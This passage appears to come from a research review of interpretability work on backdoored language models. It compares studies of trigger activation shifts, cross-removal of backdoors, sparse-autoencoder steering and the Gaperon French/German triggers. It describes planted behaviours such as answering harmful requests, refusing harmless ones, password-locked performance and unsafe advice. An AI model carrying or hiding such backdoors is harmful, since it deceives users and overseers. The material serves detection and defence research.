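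They also changed the form of the trigger for positive sentiment, replacing it with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This result covers only one pair of backdoors, which had not been among the most strongly linked. Learning to ignore strange words can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to the fixed-sentence triggers, which mostly kept working.

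### What CASD measures

To explain which removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. It doesn't compare trigger shifts. It compares how two removal procedures change the model's response to the same trigger. For each attention head and each of the small networks between them, let

d(r, b) = the average distance between its activation before and after removing backdoor r, on texts that end with trigger b

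CASD(r, b) = Σ | d(r, b) − d(b, b) |

The sum runs over all these components, using activations at the last token. A low value means that removing r changed each component about as much as removing b did.

CASD ignores the direction of the changes. If one removal moves an activation from h to h + v and the other moves it to h − v, the changes are opposite, but their straight-line distances are equal, so they add nothing to CASD. The usual version of the measure uses cosine distance instead, but it also reduces each change to a single number. A low CASD therefore can't be treated as a high cosine similarity between the changes two removals cause, much less between those two triggers cause.

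CASD closely tracked the remaining attack success rate. Their rank correlation was about 0.9 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on the Gaperon models, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. Success rates stayed high until CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. These figures pool all the backdoors in a model, and the correlation was weaker for some individual backdoors. On Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 across the six backdoors that the model had learned properly.

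The correlation is still poor evidence that similarity predicts which backdoors a removal will disable. Bouger and colleagues calculated CASD after each training step, on texts containing the same trigger whose success they were measuring. Once the French trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the model's activations at the last token no longer lead to French output, so they should resemble those of a model whose French backdoor was removed deliberately. A low CASD may therefore result from the backdoor's failure rather than cause it. Testing whether similarity predicts this failure would require a measurement made before the removal, such as the cosine between the two trigger shifts.

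### Backdoors trained in separate models

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each backdoor into a separate copy of a model, so no backdoor could reuse mechanisms learned for another. They found their five shared SAE features by comparing clean models with backdoored ones, not by measuring how a trigger shifts activations. This comparison can make a feature look important if fine-tuning changes it on every prompt, even when the trigger has no effect on it.

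Their steering tests are therefore the stronger evidence. The table gives results for three of the features in Qwen3-8B. "Suppressed" is how much the attack success rate fell on triggered prompts, and "added" is the share of clean prompts that produced the target behaviour.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459: suppressed, added | Feature 25828: suppressed, added | Feature 33881: suppressed, added |
|---|---|---|---|
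| Answers harmful requests | 98%, 58% | 89%, 2% | 98%, 44% |
| Writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100%, 1% | 97%, 98% | 8%, 1% |
| Works only with a password | 0%, 100% | 0%, 3% | 0%, 94% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0%, 1% | 100%, 39% | 44%, 11% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 14%, 78% | 81%, 0% | 79%, 13% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22%, 10% | 5%, 13% | 42%, 30% |

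Shared compliance does not easily explain the second row. Adding feature 25828 made the model write the attacker's odd sentence on nearly every clean prompt, and suppressing the same feature in another model stopped it from answering harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch a model into a different mode, and that each model's training determines what it does in that mode. Adding feature 25828 to a model with no backdoor would help test this, because the sentence should not appear if they are right.

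The rest of the table doesn't support the idea that the backdoors share a single switch. No feature controls all of them, and feature 25828, which worked very well for the odd sentence, caused harmful answers on only 2% of clean prompts. The password model normally refuses to work without the password, so adding a feature that unlocks it produces compliance, as in the jailbreak model. The refusal backdoor, which requires the opposite, was hard to set off with any of the features. This difference between compliance and refusal fits the behavioural explanation better.

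Mahmoud and colleagues also averaged the difference between triggered and clean activations for one backdoor and applied it to the others. This average is close to a trigger shift, and it carried over surprisingly well in some cases. Adding it produced the "WATCHING" sentence on 99% of clean prompts, and subtracting it reduced the success of the refusal backdoor by 77%. Subtracting it did nothing to stop the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and almost nothing to stop the one planted by editing weights.

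The same kind of direction was a weak detector. Its average score for separating triggered from clean prompts ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If these backdoors' trigger shifts were as closely aligned as those Iwahana and colleagues measured, a single direction should have separated the prompts better.

Mahmoud and colleagues then used concept ablation fine-tuning to try to prevent backdoors from forming. This method removes the directions of the shared features from the activations while the model trains on the poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate after training from 95% to 3% for harmful answers, from 100% to 0% for the "WATCHING" sentence, and from 100% to 9% for misjudged sentiment. Refusal backdoors were more resistant, and on a small Gemma model the country backdoor's success rate only fell from 32% to 29%.

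This shows that the features matter for learning several different behaviours, but there is no control that removes an equal number of other active features. Removing those might also slow the learning of any new behaviour. The check on general ability doesn't rule this out, because the two largest Qwen models scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, with or without the method, which is what guessing would give.

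A backdoor that works through its subject matter may not use the shared features at all. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on prompts that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content. The year then biased the model's answers to unrelated questions. The five shared features had no reliable effect on this model. Only two features controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew and Israel.

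Weights offer another way to compare separately trained backdoors. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, a defence that builds a prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses the components of a new model that align with it. It outperformed six other defences on two language models, and clean models showed little alignment with the prototype. Some pattern in the weights therefore probably recurs across backdoors, but similar weight changes can produce different activation shifts if their triggers feed different inputs into them.

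For backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, shared compliance is enough to explain most of the similarity and much of the removal. The odd sentence and the links between language and letter case suggest something more general, though it doesn't extend to every backdoor. None of these studies reports the cosine similarity between the activation shifts caused by two triggers with different behaviours, or by triggers learned by separate models. Copies fine-tuned from the same base model should have similar enough activation spaces for the second comparison.

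## Language-switching triggers compared with the model's ordinary language direction

A trigger can make a model do something ordinary, such as write French, through internal states that look unlike those it normally uses to do so. The best evidence comes from three studies of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with planted backdoors. The studies compare a trigger shift (the change a trigger causes in the model's activations) with a behaviour direction (here, the model's ordinary direction for French).

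In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They mixed harmless backdoors into the pretraining text to give other researchers a realistic case to study. In 25,600 samples, three Latin words follow an English passage, and the text then continues in French. Another 25,600 samples use three different Latin words and continue in German. The models saw each sample only once. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers switched the language about 90% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% of the time in the other two.

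### Following the French trigger through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They measured the model's preference for French as

D = average score of a set of French tokens − average score of a set of English tokens

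where the scores are those the model gives to each candidate for the next token. The median of D was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

To find out which components matter, they used activation patching. They ran a triggered prompt and saved its activations, then ran the same prompt with the trigger's embeddings replaced by random noise. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one saved activation copied in. The effect of that activation is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

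recovery = (D patched − D noisy) / (D triggered − D noisy)

The trigger consists of three words, split into nine tokens. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from these tokens into the last one, where the model makes its prediction. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. Reordering the three words had little effect, except that a complete reversal lowered the success rate from 98.9% to 69.8%. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

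The last token carries the signal from layer 8 to layer 30. Kulumba and colleagues tested this by replacing the last token's activation at one layer of a triggered run with the noisy version. The preference for French disappeared whichever of these layers they chose. Random noise often made the model write gibberish, so they repeated the test at three layers with common English words in place of the trigger, and about 95% of the preference still disappeared.

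The test shows where the signal is but not its direction. The last token's activation also holds everything else the model uses to choose the next word, and replacing it sometimes made the output nonsensical. Removing only the trigger shift from that activation would be a more specific test.

### What the 63% refers to

The small network in layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into French. Copying its output from the triggered run into the noisy run recovered about 62% of the preference (Kulumba and colleagues also report 63%). Using their median values, that would raise D from about −0.9 to 3.1, compared with 5.5 for the full trigger. The percentage is therefore the share of the gap in D that was recovered, not the share of prompts that switch to French or the share of the trigger shift that lies along some French direction.

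The 62% shows that the last layer's output alone can restore most of the preference, but it isn't quite a share of a total. The next-largest effect came from attention in layer 17, at 22% with a wide margin of error, and Kulumba and colleagues add the two to get 84%. But the same method gave the small networks in layers 5 to 30 effects of −5% to −20% each, which they regard as an artefact of patching one component at a time. Those 26 values would sum to between −130% and −520%, so the effects of separate components can't be added up.

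### Probes that still label the state English

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer, on 30 sentences in both languages, to classify activations as French or English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French with high confidence at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero from layer 17 to layer 26, then close to 1 at the last layer. But replacing the last token's activation at any layer from 17 to 26 stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present throughout those layers. The researchers conclude that the signal takes a detour through a subspace orthogonal to the natural French direction.

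That is a stronger claim than the probes support. A linear probe computes

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b

and the trigger shift t changes z by w · t. If t is perpendicular to w, z doesn't change and the label stays English. But suppose z is −10 on English text and the trigger raises it by 5. The probability of French then rises only from 0.005% to 0.7%, which still looks like zero on a plot, even though the trigger has moved the activation halfway to the boundary.

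The probe's direction, w, is also somewhat uncertain. With only 60 training sentences in 4,096 dimensions, many different directions separate the two languages perfectly, and w is only one of them.

Kulumba and colleagues tried to check the geometry more directly by subtracting each English sentence's activation from that of its French translation and averaging the differences to get a natural French direction. The differences were consistent with one another only in layers 0 to 5. They write that in the layers where the signal was best hidden, there was no stable axis for it to be orthogonal to. They projected whole activations onto the French direction but report no cosine between it and the trigger shift, and they leave open whether the two directions can be separated.

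The comparison also confuses the language of the text so far with the language of the next word. In the ordinary French examples, the text so far is French, while in a triggered prompt it is English followed by Latin, and only the next word should be French. A fairer comparison would use an English prompt that asks for a French translation. If the probes also labelled that prompt English in the middle layers, the label would reflect language switching in general rather than the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues' test inputs include no such prompts.

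The probes show that the trigger doesn't put the model into the state it has when it processes French text, but the trigger shift could still have a component along the direction the model uses to produce French output.

### Heads that respond to both the trigger and ordinary French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group of researchers, seems to point the other way. It argues that the triggers take over components the model already uses for language. It covers all three model sizes and also uses activation patching, but with a better control than random noise. For each language, the researchers wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. Swapping a real trigger for a fake one removes what is specific to the trigger while leaving three odd Latin words in the prompt.

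For each attention head, they copied its average output under the real trigger into a run with a fake trigger and measured how much more likely this made the first word of the correct French continuation. They then did the same without triggers, copying from runs with a French context into runs with an English context. This gave two lists of the ten most important heads, one for the trigger and one for natural French.

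They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, meaning that the lists of ten shared five and six heads. Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18, or three shared heads, to 0.43. Random lists would give less than 0.01.

As with random vectors, that baseline is probably too low. Some heads may matter for almost any large change in what the model writes next, and these would appear on both lists even if the trigger had no special link to language. Heads that matter for another kind of switch, such as from prose to code, would be a better comparison. The model relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, as for French and German, so planting the backdoors didn't create these language heads.

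The same paper comes closest to measuring the angle between the trigger's direction and the ordinary language direction. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, it compares the average output after the trigger with the average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where the cosine was 0.13. Cosines between French and German were closer to zero, so a component common to all the head's outputs can't explain the match within a language. The 0.37 was for French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the case that Kulumba and colleagues studied. By the earlier calculation, about 14% of one vector's squared length then lies along the other, so even in a shared head the trigger's effect is mostly different from that of ordinary French.

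Disabling the shared heads made the correct German continuation less likely both with the trigger and in ordinary text, so triggered and ordinary German both depend on those heads. Disabling them had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that a model trained on so much French has other ways of producing it. If so, the overlap shows that the French trigger acts through these heads, but not that it needs them.

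### Do the two papers conflict?

Comparing heads shows which components respond, while comparing directions shows what state the activations are in, so the two comparisons mostly measure different things. A head can respond to two perpendicular changes in its input and produce similar outputs for both, just as later layers turned Jacob G-W's perpendicular code vectors into similar activations. Sharing a head therefore doesn't require sharing a direction in the layers before it.

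The layers fit together as well. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the two papers give this sequence:

| Layers | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Many heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last one |
| 17 | Attention has the second-largest effect, and one head here responds to both the French and German triggers |
| 17 to 26 | Probes label the last token's activation English |
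| 27 and 30 | Three heads respond strongly to both the trigger and ordinary French |
| 31 | The small network's output restores about 62% of the preference for French |

The shared heads come just after the layers where the probes fail. The trigger's signal may therefore stay separate from the model's ordinary French signal through the middle of the network and merge with it near the end. Kulumba and colleagues take a similar view, and say that the last layer processes the two signals in the same way.

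However, Kulumba and colleagues report no notable contribution from the attention in layers 27 and 30, where the other paper finds its clearest shared heads. Different methods may explain this disagreement. One method corrupts the trigger with noise and scores a fixed set of French words, while the other uses fake triggers and scores the correct next word. Running both on the same prompts would settle the disagreement.

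Token position may explain why these results differ so much from those for refusal. Kim and colleagues found that their refusal backdoor overlapped substantially with ordinary refusal, but they averaged activations over the response, whereas Kulumba and colleagues looked at the last token before any French appears. Once the model has written a few French words, those words are part of its input, so its activations should look more like those for ordinary French text.

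### Features that stop the switch and features that cause it

Antoun and colleagues also used Gaperon models in their SAE experiments. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with a sample of pretraining text, so theirs is the only one of the three studies that controls for a normal request to change language. They then deleted up to ten of the features that best distinguished the triggered prompts, and separately added single features to clean prompts.

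At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one SAE trained on text with extra triggered examples gave these results:

| Share of continuations in the trigger's language | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, activations passed through the SAE | 82% | 92% |
| Same, with the selected features deleted | 3% | 0% |
| Clean prompts, with the best single feature added | 89% | 0% |

After the deletion, most continuations were in English rather than gibberish, so the features were necessary for the switch. For German, the features that the trigger needed were not enough to cause the switch. For French, the SAE contained features that stopped the switch and at least one that caused it.

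Antoun and colleagues don't say which feature produced the 89%, so it is unclear whether the necessary and sufficient French features are the same. There is reason to doubt that they are, because the best detector of the French trigger in this SAE, feature 11807, is also the best detector of the German one, so it can't select the language. It seems to represent the presence of a trigger. A feature shared by both triggers would fit the finding by Bouger and colleagues that removing either Gaperon backdoor also removes the other.

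The steering formula makes it even less likely that feature 11807 caused the switch:

h′ = h + α m d

Here d is the feature's direction, α is a strength of up to 4, and m is the feature's highest activation on clean prompts. A feature that fires almost only on triggers has a very small m, perhaps zero, so this formula would barely change the activations. The feature that produced French therefore probably also fires on ordinary text. Features were eligible for the test even if they distinguished triggered prompts poorly, so this one could easily have represented French in general. The formula might also explain why steering towards German failed, because a trigger feature for German may never have been added strongly enough.

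Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed every triggered example, which is closer to the position of a defender who doesn't know the trigger. These SAEs still contained directions that cause the same behaviour as the triggers. At layer 15, adding one feature from such an SAE produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and adding another produced German on 93%.

These SAEs seem to have missed the trigger's own signal. Passing triggered prompts' activations through them without deleting any features cut the French rate to 16% and the German rate to 0%. The trigger may move activations in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, which an SAE trained on ordinary text can't reproduce. That would support the idea of a detour. But some SAEs trained with extra triggered examples also lost the signal, with French falling to 0% and German to between 11% and 33%, so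 the loss may be partly due to poor reconstruction in general. Testing whether ordinary translation requests still work when their activations pass through the same SAEs would help distinguish these explanations.

### What an adversary asked for French might find

These results suggest that a latent adversary optimized only to make Gaperon write French could find an ordinary French direction without using the trigger's pathway. None of these studies ran such a search, so this is an inference. They all started with the known trigger, and even for the SAEs trained without it, researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

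The inference is strongest for the middle layers, where directions learned from ordinary text can by themselves make the model produce French or German, and the trigger's signal appears to be somewhere else. A model trained on so much French should contain many such directions for the adversary to find. The adversary would then have the same problem as Qin and colleagues, whose vectors produced a response without revealing its trigger. Easley and Farquhar had to train their backdoored models to keep the trigger's route separate from the ordinary one, but in Gaperon some separation seems to have arisen from pretraining alone.

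The adversary might not avoid the trigger's path altogether. The trigger switches the language extremely reliably, so its direction may produce more French than the ordinary language direction does at the same vector length. Antoun and colleagues' steering tests can't rule this out, since they probably gave the trigger features too little strength. A search with a tight length limit might then find the trigger's direction, and one without a limit could find a mix of the two.

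Gaperon would be a good model for testing this, because its weights are public and both triggers are known. One could search for a vector that produces French when added to the last token of clean English prompts at layer 20, then compute its cosine similarity with the shifts that the trigger and a request for a French translation each cause at the same layer and token. Repeating the search at layer 30 would show whether the distinction disappears once the two routes have joined.
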